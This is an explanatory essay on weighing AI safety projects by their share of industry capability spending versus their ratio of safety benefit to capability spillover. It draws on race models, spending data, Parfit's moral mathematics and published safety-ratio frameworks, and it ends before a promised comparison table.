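# Judging AI safety projects by their share of capability spending or by their ratio of safety benefit to capability spillover

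## What is the small-share argument for ignoring a project's effect on AI capabilities?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through unintended behaviour or misuse. AI capabilities are what those systems can do, such as writing software, proving theorems or carrying out long tasks without help. Safety and capabilities work share many methods and models, and often the same people, so a safety project can also make AI systems more capable. This side effect is a drawback for anyone who thinks that AI is advancing faster than the means of controlling it.

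Supporters of such projects often reply that the leading AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so a project that costs a million or two cannot noticeably change the pace of progress, and its effect on capabilities can be ignored. This small-share argument concerns decisions about single projects, such as whether a foundation should make a particular grant or whether a researcher should take up a particular topic.

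### Differential technological development

The concern about side effects goes back to differential technological development, a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The principle is to hold back technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that lower it. Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole, according to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

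*Differential technological development*, a collection of extracts on the same forum, includes some of Bostrom's original examples. In biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted the development of biological weapons delayed as much as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers acquire the means of attack. He thought that work which helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security, unless it is done by countries that one considers responsible.

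The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive more than the overall speed, because changing the order can change what happens and not only when. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the same collection, illustrated the difference by imagining that somebody had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People alive in that century would have gained a great deal, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

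Faster AI progress is not automatically bad on this view. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies worth promoting. He reasoned that it could help with other dangers, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Counting a side effect on capabilities as a harm requires the further premise that safety work takes time and that faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for it before advanced AI arrives. People disagree about how much less time it leaves and how much harm that does.

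The idea circulated for years within a small community. In 2022 a preprint, *Differential technology development*, tried to bring it to a wider audience of researchers and policymakers. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea within AI. It proposes limiting the most dangerous capabilities while encouraging those that help society manage the risks, such as forecasting and policy analysis. Forethought considers the ability to do AI research and engineering the most worrying, because progress could become extremely fast once AI fully automates that work. It also accepts that it could be worth "increasing the risk from dangerous capabilities a little" in return for more of the helpful ones. Judging whether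 that trade is worthwhile requires at least a rough estimate of both the added risk and the benefit.

### Safety benefit, capability spillover and counterfactual effect

Suppose a foundation gives a small team $1 million to build an AI tool that finds and fixes security flaws in free software that hospitals, banks and AI companies all rely on.

The grant's *safety benefit* is how much it advances the work needed to make advanced AI go well. Here the benefit comes from the repairs, which leave fewer ways in for criminals who use AI to break into computer systems and for spies who want to steal an AI company's most powerful model.

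The project's *capability spillover*, often called its "capabilities externality", is how much it also advances general AI capabilities. To build the tool, the team might assemble thousands of examples of faulty code with correct repairs, or discover a way to keep an AI agent working reliably for many hours. If the team publishes either, AI companies can use it to train models that are generally better at programming. Programming is a large part of building AI, so this spillover would advance a capability close to the one that worries Forethought most.

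An attacker might use the tool to find flaws and exploit them instead of repairing them. That harm would lower the project's safety benefit, but it does not count as capability spillover here, because it need not make AI systems more capable.

Both quantities are *counterfactual effects*, meaning the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. If another group would have repaired the same flaws three months later, the grant has added three months of protection, however long the repairs last. If AI companies would have discovered the team's training method within a month, the spillover is a head start of at most a month. The foundation has to apply this test to both the benefit and the spillover, rather than crediting the grant with every flaw the tool repairs while discounting the spillover because someone else would have made the same discovery.

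The small-share argument starts from spending because spending is much easier to observe than safety benefit or capability spillover. But spending doesn't measure either one, since a cheap project can produce a lot of either and an expensive project almost none.

### How much do AI companies spend?

The largest figure in common use is the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' October guidance and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (Axios, 2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle expected to have spent about $750 billion on AI data centres by the end of the year.

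Capital spending is a poor measure of what companies spend on making AI more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's resources, defines cash capital spending as purchases of property and equipment, which excludes researchers' salaries but includes a good deal that has little to do with AI research. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud computing division, by Fitzgerald's count, and the rest to its other businesses. One year's purchases also serve many years of work. Google told investors that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest to data centres with lives of seven to 40 years.

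The leading AI developers also don't use most of the world's AI computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Figures for individual developers come closer to measuring capability spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Only part of such a budget goes towards better models, however, because a developer's compute also serves paying customers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, citing the company's amended share prospectus, that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5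 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This covers all operating costs, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The research firm Sacra puts the quarter's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion, but this figure doesn't separate research from other uses either.

The latest figure that comes close to research spending alone is for 2025. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's total expenses that year at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on compute for training models and $2.7 billion on compute for running them for customers. The 2026 figure is probably much higher, since Sacra reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of the year was more than four times that of the same months of 2025. Better data may follow, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the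 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for the public to track, including how a laboratory divides its compute.

| Spending | Amount | What it includes | The $1 million grant as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Data centres, servers and other long-lived assets, some unrelated to AI; no salaries | about 1 in 730,000 |
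| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | Compute for research and for customers | 1 in 50,000 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | All operating costs, for research and for customers | 1 in 17,500 |
| Anthropic's training compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Compute for developing models; no salaries | 1 in 4,100 |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice. When an AI developer rents compute from a cloud company, its payments help cover the cost of data centres already counted in the first row. The companies' totals also include what they spend on their own safety teams, so even the narrower figures are not purely capability spending.

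If foundations and governments spent $1 billion a year on AI safety (a round number for illustration, not an estimate), that would equal about 0.14% of the four companies' capital spending, or 2% of OpenAI's compute budget.

The choice of total matters a good deal, since the grant's share is nearly 180 times larger in the last row of the table than in the first. The share is still small in every row, so a supporter of the grant does not need the most favorable total to make the case.

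### The argument in its strongest form

A careful supporter claims that the repair tool's capability spillover has a very low upper limit, not that it is zero.

AI companies make progress by spending on compute, data and skilled staff, and they choose research projects largely for the capabilities that will result. The foundation's $1 million grant pays for repairing software, so each dollar of it should add no more to general capabilities than a dollar of a company's research budget, and probably adds much less. If a dollar of each adds the same amount and $50 billion buys a year of progress, the grant buys about ten and a half minutes of it. The figure is 43 seconds using the four companies' capital spending instead, and still only about two hours using Anthropic's 2025 training compute, the smallest total in the table.

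The counterfactual test further reduces the upper limit on the project's effect. Companies have strong commercial reasons to find better training methods and employ many people to look for them, so somebody else would probably have soon discovered whatever the team discovers. The extent to which this is true of an advance is called its *redundancy*.

Finally, estimating spillover takes scarce expert time. A foundation that spends weeks estimating an effect worth ten minutes of progress could have used those weeks to find a better project. The supporter concludes that the foundation should ignore spillover and judge the grant on its safety benefit.

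An older argument also relies on redundancy. Bostrom described and rejected it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Scientists who oppose funding cuts to a risky field often say that the cuts would be futile, since somebody will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. Bostrom answered that funding can affect when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that these things matter too. The small-share argument is harder to dismiss this way, because its supporters can agree that timing matters but reply that the grant changes it by only minutes.

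The argument's weakest step is assuming that a dollar of safety funding advances capabilities no more than a dollar of a company's own spending. This is plausible for routine work, such as testing the repair tool on one program after another. It is less plausible for new ideas, because a method that costs very little to discover can improve every model whose developers adopt it. A budget share measures a project's funding rather than its effect on capabilities. Still, most projects do not produce such an idea, and for those the ceiling is a reasonable first estimate.

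### One number where the question needs two

Even if the ceiling is right, it limits only the capability spillover, and the foundation's decision also depends on the safety benefit. A second $1 million grant might go to a team that builds a similar tool and publishes similar training methods, but repairs only flaws that no attacker would ever have found. Both grants would be the same share of capability spending and have the same ceiling of ten and a half minutes. Under the small-share argument, both are equally acceptable, even though only the first protects hospitals.

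A supporter would answer that the foundation should reject the second grant because it lacks safety benefit. That is correct, but the reason depends on a separate estimate of the grant's effect on safety, not on the size of OpenAI's budget. The small-share argument doesn't include such an estimate.

The share can also change while the project stays the same. The four companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years, so a $1 million grant's share is now little more than a third of what it was in 2024. The smaller share doesn't make the team's repairs more valuable or its published methods less useful to the companies.

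Bostrom noticed a similar one-sidedness in the futility argument, which says that others will do the work anyway. Scientists use it to oppose cuts to their funding but almost never to oppose increases, even though it also implies that the extra money would be wasted. Supporters of a safety grant are similarly tempted to claim that $1 million is too little to affect AI capabilities but enough to affect AI safety. These claims may both be true, but the one about safety needs its own evidence. A tool that speeds up capability progress by ten and a half minutes is worthwhile if it moves safety work forward by a week, but not if it moves it forward by only a second.

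## Why does a tiny share of capability spending not settle the question?

A funder weighing ten minutes of capability progress against a week of safety progress needs a reason to compare the two in units of time. Picturing the two kinds of work as a race provides one. The numbers in this race are invented for illustration and are not estimates of how far either field has come.

### A race between safety and capabilities

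Suppose that AI becomes dangerous after another C units of capability work, and that the world can handle it after another S units of safety work. If researchers complete g units of capability work and f units of safety work a year, dangerous AI arrives in C/g years and the safety work is finished in S/f years. The safety margin is C/g − S/f, and if it is positive, the safety work is ready in time.

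Now add a project that contributes s units of safety work and c units of capability work that nobody would otherwise have done. The remaining work shrinks to S − s and C − c, so the margin becomes (C − c)/g − (S − s)/f. Subtracting the old margin from the new one leaves the project's net effect:

s/f − c/g

The project brings the safety work forward by s/f years and dangerous AI forward by c/g years, and it helps if s/f is larger than c/g. This comparison doesn't include S or C, so in this model a funder doesn't need to know when dangerous AI will arrive.

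Both fractions are also shares of a year's progress. If safety researchers make 10 units of progress a year and a project adds 0.1, it adds 1% of a year's safety progress. The *share comparison* compares that 1% with the project's share of a year's capability progress. The small-share argument uses only the capability share.

In the race, one month of faster safety research exactly offsets one month of faster capability progress. Many people would weigh them differently, for instance because faster AI progress also leaves less time for new laws, which safety research can't replace. The *acceleration weight*, w, is the number of months of faster safety research needed to offset one month of faster capability progress. A project then helps when s/f is larger than w × c/g, or equivalently, when s/c is larger than w × f/g, which is the *break-even ratio*.

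A project's size doesn't affect whether it passes. If s and c both become a hundred times smaller, so does the net effect, but its sign stays the same.

### Three projects with the same capability share

Suppose safety researchers complete 10 units of work a year and capability researchers complete 1,000. Three projects each add 0.1 units of capability work, which is 0.01% of a year's capability progress and brings dangerous AI forward by 53 minutes. The projects differ only in how much safety work they add.

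| Project | Safety work added | Share of a year's safety progress | Safety work comes forward by | Net effect at weight 1 | Net effect at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.0005 units | 0.005% | 26 minutes | 26 minutes lost | 8.3 hours lost |
| Middling | 0.005 units | 0.05% | 4.4 hours | 3.5 hours gained | 4.4 hours lost |
| Strong | 0.05 units | 0.5% | 44 hours | 43 hours gained | 35 hours gained |

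These projects all have the same share of capability spending. But at either weight, the weak project does harm and the strong one helps. People who use different weights will disagree about the middling project even if they agree on every fact about it.

Even the strong project adds twice as much capability work as safety work. It still helps because the safety field is a hundred times slower, so a unit of safety work moves the safety finishing date a hundred times as far as a unit of capability work moves the capability finishing date. The break-even ratio is therefore only 0.01 at weight 1 and 0.1 at weight 10. Supporters of safety projects are right that the capability field's size counts in their favour, and the share comparison fully accounts for it.

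### How negligible losses add up

A funder who approves the weak project because it loses only 26 minutes has the same reason to approve the next one like it. A thousand such projects, each with a capability share of only 0.01%, would bring dangerous AI forward by about 37 days and safety work by about 18, for a net loss of about 18 days.

If the safety field spent $1 billion a year in grants of $1 million, it would make a thousand grants a year, and the small-share argument would justify every one. If each sped up capabilities by the earlier ceiling of ten and a half minutes, together they would speed them up by about a week. That could be well worth it or a serious mistake, depending on what the grants achieved for safety.

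A shift of 26 minutes would almost certainly not decide whether the safety work is ready in time. But if nobody knows the safety margin, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between five years too late and five years to spare, the shift has a 1 in 200,000 chance of turning a narrow success into a failure. The thousand weak projects together have a chance of about 1 in 200, which few people would call negligible when the failure is a catastrophe.

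### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly with examples about water, votes and pollution. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described five "mistakes in moral mathematics" that people make when many of them contribute to one result. His points about shares, small chances and small effects apply directly to the small-share argument.

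It is a mistake to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are already on their way. If you join them, your share of the rescue is a fifth of a hundred lives, or 20. You could instead save ten other people on your own. If you count by shares, you should join the four, but then the ten die needlessly, because the four would have saved the miners without you.

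Judging an act by your share of the total benefit can also understate its value. Suppose that only four people, including you, can reach the platform to rescue a hundred miners, and that you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the platform rescue is 25 lives, so by that measure you would go elsewhere and save the 50, and the hundred miners would die. Parfit concluded that people should ignore shares and choose the act that leaves others best off, even when many other people's acts are also part of the cause.

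A project's share of capability spending misleads in both of these ways. A team that publishes a training method every AI company already has is like the fifth person on the platform, because it has a share of the spending but no effect. A team that finds the one missing piece of a method that companies have almost worked out is like one of the four essential rescuers, because the advance would have had to wait without it, even if its budget is tiny.

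The share comparison starts from the counterfactual effects s and c, and divides them by the yearly totals only to convert them into time. Despite its name, it therefore avoids the mistake of making anyone's credit depend on how many others took part.

### Small chances and small effects

Parfit also rejected the idea that chances below some threshold don't matter morally. On one estimate he cited, a voter in a large, closely divided state had about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Since there were then about 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting was twice the average benefit per American of electing the better candidate, and voting was worthwhile if that outweighed the burden of voting. The blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) calls the error of treating a tiny chance as no chance "rounding to zero".

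The ceiling on the repair tool's spillover leaves out chances like these. Suppose the team building the tool has a one in a thousand chance of discovering a method that brings capabilities forward by a month. That chance alone adds about 44 minutes of expected spillover, four times the ceiling. The probability is invented, but the example shows how an unlikely discovery can add more expected spillover than everything else the team does.

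Small effects on many people also need to be added up. In Parfit's commuter example, someone who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Most people would consider two seconds trivial, but the delays total about 33 minutes. If the driver saves less than that, the trip wastes more time than it saves. When most people in a city ignore such small delays, everyone sits in traffic.

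In a talk late in his life, Parfit made the point on a larger scale. In his example, a million people can each give either one person an extra year of life or a million people an extra minute each. The year looks more valuable, but if they all choose the minutes, every recipient gains about a million minutes, or nearly two years.

Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit's conclusion but called his three main arguments for it "highly questionable". She thought the conclusion mattered for the many people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak may have harmed slightly and imperceptibly.

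### Do tiny contributions make any difference?

The deeper dispute is about contributions too small for anyone to notice. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. No man can feel the difference one pint makes, yet people agree that the donors should pour in their water.

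In 1984 Parfit thought the safest explanation was that the donors *together* relieve a great deal of thirst. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that it is enough to look at the effects of each single act. He argued that a donor who arrives at a partly filled cart has the same reason to add a pint whether the water in it came from other donors or from a rain gutter. He also said to use an act's marginal effect, meaning what this one act adds, wherever that differs from the average effect of all such acts, as it does when the cart is already full and another pint would run down the drain.

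Other philosophers doubt that a single drop makes any difference. Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. On her view, a contribution helps only if it makes progress towards the outcome, and otherwise it is superfluous.

Zach Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, replies that even a drop must be able to make a difference. He imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller at the bottom moves to the top, and everybody else moves down a step, so each of them loses one drop. If a drop never affects anyone's suffering, none of them is worse off, while she is much better off, so total suffering must have fallen. But each step still has one traveller and the same canteen as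 before. If the travellers all feel thirst alike, the total can't have changed, so the claim that a drop never matters must be false.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, show how to strengthen this argument. They also note that one could resist it by denying that an outcome improves whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. They don't think this saves the claim that a drop never matters, because another convincing argument against that claim doesn't rely on this principle.

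A funder can judge an AI project without settling this dispute. The puzzle about the drops is whether a change too small to feel can affect how somebody feels. The result of the race, however, depends on which side finishes first, whether or not anybody notices the last few minutes. Barnett calls situations like this threshold cases, with voting as the standard example, and says that at least some of them can be solved simply by multiplying the chance of crossing the threshold by the effect of crossing it.

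He adds that Nefsky and Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, think this solution fails in some threshold cases. A similar problem can arise in AI. If a company can't train its next model until a new data centre opens, a method that saves its researchers an hour may not make the model arrive any sooner. A funder with evidence of such delays should lower its estimate of capability spillover. But safety researchers also wait for computing power and access to new models, so the funder may need to lower its estimate of the safety benefit too.

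### When small size does matter

Parfit accepted that we can usually ignore a very small chance of harm when few people are at risk and the chance won't recur many times. A small share of capability spending is also useful in judging a safety project, but we still need to consider the project's safety benefit.

One is to limit the harm a mistake can do. If the repair tool's ceiling of ten and a half minutes is right, a funder who uses a weight of 10 loses at most an hour and three quarters by approving it, even if the tool does nothing for safety. With a programme a thousand times as large, the funder could lose about ten weeks, so it makes sense to examine that programme much more closely.

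A careful assessment can also cost more than it is worth when a grant is small, because a study takes about as much staff time for a small grant as for a large one. The middling project at weight 1 would lose 4.4 hours instead of gaining 3.5 if it produced ten times the expected spillover. If the chance of that were one in ten, a study that reliably detected it would save 26 minutes on average. If the project cost $1 million and the study cost $20,000 that would otherwise have bought safety progress at the project's own rate, the study would be worthwhile, because the funder would give up about five minutes to save 26.

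For a $50,000 project with the same ratio, the study would still use up five minutes but save little more than one, so the funder should skip it. But if the funder expects to support a hundred such projects that all use the same method, one study could inform every decision and save about two hours for the same five minutes. Funders can therefore reasonably skip studies of individual small grants while still studying the types of grant they make often.

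A low ceiling on spillover is most useful when combined with good evidence of a safety benefit. At a weight of 10, the repair tool is worthwhile if it brings safety work forward by only an hour and three quarters, or 0.02% of a year's safety progress. The $1 million grant is 0.1% of a $1 billion safety field. If the project achieved as much per dollar as the rest of that field, it would produce five times the required benefit, and a rough estimate of its benefit would be enough to justify it.

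This argument is much better than one based on capability spending alone, and it may well hold for many safety projects. But it assumes that the project is about as productive as the average, and we can't tell that from its budget. The team whose repairs protect nobody also receives 0.1% of the field's money. The supporter could show that the flaws matter by pointing to similar ones that attackers have used.

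Critics of safety projects can also misuse small numbers. A project's safety benefit may be just as tiny as its spillover, which is a reason to compare the two but doesn't show which is larger. The strong project and the weak one have the same capability share. A funder who rejected every project with any spillover would turn down both, and would give up 44 hours of safety progress to avoid 53 minutes of capability progress.

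## What ratio of safety benefit to capability spillover must a project beat?

A funder who tolerates some capability spillover needs to know how much safety benefit makes up for it. In the race, the break-even ratio was w × f/g, the acceleration weight times the speed of safety research relative to capability research. AI safety researchers have proposed other ways to set the break-even ratio. The highest ratio in their examples is more than 300 times the lowest, mainly because some researchers compare a project with the work that remains and others compare it with the work the world is already doing.

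### Comparing a project with the work that remains

*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) compares projects with the work still to be done. It considers whether an artificial general intelligence, an AI that could perform every intellectual task a human can, would be "friendly", meaning that it would have values humans favour. Its model is also a race, in which the AI will be unfriendly if the capability work needed for a general AI finishes before the safety work needed for a friendly one.

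The *friendliness ratio* is the remaining safety work divided by the remaining capability work, or S/C. In the main example, 2,000 units of safety work and 200 units of capability work remain, so the ratio is 10. A project does net good only if it produces more than 10 units of safety work for each unit of capability work. The *leakage ratio* is the inverse, the capability work produced per unit of safety work, and in this example it must be below 0.1 for a project to do net good.

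Gooen and Shovelain applied this limit to three imaginary projects. A simulation of a rat produces six times as much safety work as capability work, but the resulting leakage ratio of 0.17 is too high to pass. A mathematics paper passes with a friendliness ratio of 11, and technical advocacy for friendly AI passes with 14.

The rat simulation fails because it raises the ratio of safety work to capability work left for others to do. If it adds 6 units of safety work and 1 unit of capability work, 1,994 and 199 units remain, so the friendliness ratio rises from 10 to 10.02 and later projects have to make up the shortfall. If the mathematics paper adds 11 units and 1 unit, 1,989 and 199 remain, and the ratio falls slightly below 10. In general, a project lowers the ratio from S/C to (S − s)/(C − c) exactly when s/c is higher than S/C.

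A project must beat an even higher ratio when little capability work remains. If 2,000 units of safety work and only 20 units of capability work remain, the friendliness ratio is 100, so even a project that produced 20 units of safety work for each unit of capability work would make matters worse.

A group that meets the ratio can still lose the race if everybody else falls short of it. Gooen and Shovelain's second model concerns a group that takes responsibility for getting the safety work done in time while the rest of the world carries on as before. The safety work finishes first only if

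(group's safety work + others' safety work) > S/C × (group's capability work + others' capability work)

where all four amounts are yearly. To take some invented figures, let the rest of the world produce 97 units of capability work and 3 units of safety work a year. With S/C at 10, the group needs about 967 units of safety work a year even if it leaks nothing. If it leaks 10 units of capability work a year, it needs 1,067. Its leakage ratio can then be only about 0.009, less than a tenth of what the simpler model allows.

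Gooen and Shovelain called the numbers in their example "a bit depressing", but found it somewhat reassuring that leaked work does harm only if it reaches whoever eventually builds a general AI. Safety groups could therefore share risky results with one another, as long as they kept them among themselves.

### Comparing a project with the rest of the world

Other AI safety researchers have proposed a much lower bar. They assume that AI goes well if the ratio of everyone's total safety work (F) to everyone's total capability work (G) exceeds some level. Nobody knows what that level is, so any increase in F/G improves the chance of reaching it.

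A project that adds s and c changes the world's ratio to (F + s)/(G + c). This is higher than F/G when

G × (F + s) > F × (G + c)

The product FG cancels from both sides, leaving Gs > Fc, or s/c > F/G. A project therefore helps if its ratio is higher than the rest of the world's.

If 3% of the work is safety work, a project must beat a ratio of 3/97, or about 0.03. A project that is half safety and half capabilities has a ratio of 1, which is far higher. If the world has done 3 units of safety work and 97 of capability work, adding one unit of each raises safety's share from 3% to 3.9%.

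When the yearly rates are in the same proportion as the totals, this rule is the same as the share comparison with an acceleration weight of 1. The required ratio of safety benefit to capability spillover rises in proportion to the weight. The half-and-half project passes at any weight below about 32, which would reflect a very strong aversion to faster capability progress.

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, used an estimate of this kind in 2023 to answer critics who worried that some people trained by such programmes would end up working on capabilities. MATS estimated that one additional typical participant working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional typical capability researchers. It argued that safety has more easy problems left, and that most capability researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation". On that estimate, the programme breaks even if it produces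 0.1 to 0.2 safety researchers for each additional capability researcher. MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capability researchers.

These figures count people, and a headcount, like a budget, is only a rough guide to how much the people advance either field.

### Why the two rules disagree

The table applies both rules to the half-and-half project and to Gooen and Shovelain's three examples.

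| Project | Safety work per unit of capability work | Leakage ratio | Better than the rest of the world (above 0.03)? | Enough for the work that remains (above 10)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half safety, half capabilities | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Rat simulation | 6 | 0.17 | Yes | No |
| Mathematics paper | 11 | 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Technical advocacy | 14 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

Both verdicts on the half-and-half project can be correct. A funder can compare the project with the rest of the world to judge whether one more like it would help, and with the remaining work to judge whether a world made up entirely of such projects would succeed. That world wouldn't succeed, because when researchers finished the 200 units of capability work, they would have done only 200 of the 2,000 units of safety work.

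The blog post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* uses the term "dual-useness ratio" for how much a technique speeds up AI compared with how much it helps safety. A comment on the post distinguishes a ratio of progress from a project's effect on the ratio of research that still needs to be done.

One more project can improve the safety margin and still help very little. If researchers complete 97 units of capability work and 3 units of safety work a year, they will finish the 200 units of capability work in about two years and the 2,000 units of safety work in 667. A project that adds one unit of each brings the safety work forward by four months and dangerous AI forward by less than four days, but the safety work would still be finished more than 660 years after dangerous AI arrives.

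A small project can change the outcome only if the margin is already close to zero, meaning S/f is close to C/g, or equivalently, f/g is close to S/C. So in any future where a small project could change the outcome, the two rules set nearly the same threshold, provided f and g are average speeds over the whole period until advanced AI arrives, not today's speeds.

If 2,000 units of safety work and 200 units of capability work remain, the world must do about ten units of safety work for every unit of capability work from now on to succeed narrowly. Then a project that is half safety and half capability work brings dangerous AI forward by more than it brings the safety work forward. But if only about 6 units of safety work remain, the world could succeed narrowly at its present 3%, and the low bar would be right. The choice between the rules depends largely on how much safety work is left,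 which nobody has measured.

### Can a project beat the average and still do harm?

Critics of the low bar argue that today's 3% is the wrong average. The futures in which AI only just goes well may be ones where the world later becomes much more worried and moves most of its effort into safety. A funder who cares about those futures should compare a project with all the work done in them, including later work. If half of that work is on safety, the bar is 1 and the half-and-half project breaks even. If 60% is, the bar is 1.5 and the project fails.

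A project can also beat the average ratio and still do harm if the average project is harmful. A project with one unit of safety work for every 20 units of capability work has a ratio of 0.05, which is better than the average of 0.03. If the field does 97 units of capability work and 3 units of safety work a year, the project brings safety work forward by about 122 days and dangerous AI forward by about 75. With an acceleration weight of 1, that is a net gain of more than six weeks, but with a weight of 10, it is a net loss of about 21 months. The low bar is therefore safe only for someone who thinks a month of faster safety research makes up for a month of faster capability progress.

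Safety may also be a much harder problem than capabilities, in which case 100 capability researchers could finish before 10,000 safety researchers. Some safety research finds that a design is dangerous, but that finding doesn't stop anyone from building it. A higher ratio may still improve the odds, but a world with plenty of safety research could fail anyway.

### When safety work depends on capability work

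Both rules treat safety work and capability work as separate, which a reader called jessicata doubted in a comment on Gooen and Shovelain's post. On this view, safety research turns the problem of building a friendly AI into an ordinary capability problem. For example, it might show how to build one using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Any later advance in reinforcement learning would then help people build the friendly AI too.

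jessicata expected this conversion to take less work than building a general AI, and to leak relatively little. What came next would be much harder. The friendly design would probably need more advanced capabilities than an unfriendly one, so the research needed to complete it would almost certainly make unfriendly AI possible first. jessicata concluded that researchers would have to develop those capabilities in secret and avoid leaving them for too long in too many hands.

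Gooen replied that the model can accommodate this, because any capability work that a friendly AI requires counts towards the remaining safety work. But Gooen was sceptical of relying on secrecy and doubted that anyone could keep such dangerous secrets for more than 20 years.

Counting some work as both safety and capability work also changes the lower bar, because a funder must count the rest of the world's research in the same way. If all reinforcement learning research counts as both, a project that does only this research has a ratio of 1, well above the original bar of 3/97. But if all 97 units of the world's capability work also counted as safety work, the bar would rise to 100/97, and the project would narrowly fail.

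Gooen thought the model's most controversial assumption was that whichever kind of work finishes first settles the outcome. He wrote that the model "isn't very useful" if people will have a long time to correct a general AI as it develops.

Other readers objected to the units. One said the model resembled a video game in which players collect research points, whereas real research depends on particular insights, some of which both safety and capability research need. Another asked for probability distributions instead of exact numbers. Gooen and Shovelain had presented their equations as a framework and left estimating the inputs to later work. A defender of the model compared it to the Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, which helps identify what people need to find out even though several of its inputs are unknown.

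Averaging the possible values of an uncertain friendliness ratio can give opposite answers, depending on which way up a funder writes the fraction. Suppose the funder thinks the ratio is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. The average is 5.05, so the half-and-half project, with a ratio of 1, fails. But the matching limits on leakage are 10 and 0.1, which also average 5.05, and the project's leakage ratio of 1 is well within that. It is better to estimate how the project would change the chance of a catastrophe in each case, and then average those two changes.

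### Subtracting instead of dividing

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommended that safety researchers improve the "safety-capabilities ratio". It pointed out that a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model more capable in general. Since greater capability can either help or harm safety, the higher score doesn't show that the model is safer overall. It is much clearer that a researcher has improved safety if the safety score rises while general capabilities stay the same.

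Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that researchers who want to be even more cautious avoid contributing to general capabilities at all. They argued that many neglected safety problems don't require such contributions, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and then use the results.

Some safety researchers think this puts too much weight on the ratio. They prefer to subtract:

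net benefit = s − X × c

Here X is the number of units of safety work needed to offset one unit of capability work. A project that produces 10 units of safety work and 1 unit of capability work has a ratio of 10 and a net benefit of 10 − X. A smaller project that produces 1 unit of safety work and no capability work has a net benefit of 1. Its ratio is infinite, and would still be infinite if it produced only a thousandth of a unit of safety work. The larger project is better whenever X is below 9, despite its lower ratio.

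X is the break-even ratio, since s − X × c is positive exactly when s/c is larger than X. Subtracting and dividing therefore give the same answer on whether a project helps, and can differ only on which of two projects is better. If X is 3/97, the larger project is worth almost ten times as much as the smaller one. If X is 10, as in Gooen and Shovelain's example, the larger project only breaks even and the smaller one is better.

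A defender of the cautious advice can accept this arithmetic and still prefer a simple rule against spillover, because a rule that doesn't depend on researchers' estimates is harder to bend. Researchers judge the effects of their own projects, and they have reasons to judge them favorably, including competition between companies and the wish to keep working on what interests them.

The simple rule may lead researchers to abandon useful work. Choosing the smaller project gives up 9 units of safety work to avoid 1 unit of capability work. In the world with 97 units of capability work and 3 units of safety work a year, that means giving up three years of the world's safety research to avoid bringing dangerous AI forward by four days. The rule makes sense only if researchers' estimates are very unreliable or X is very high. People also disagree about which improvements count as general capabilities.

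### Ranking projects when money is limited

To decide whether one project should go ahead, a funder only needs to know whether its ratio is above break-even. Choosing between several good projects requires more information. The table compares three invented projects, with X set at 1.

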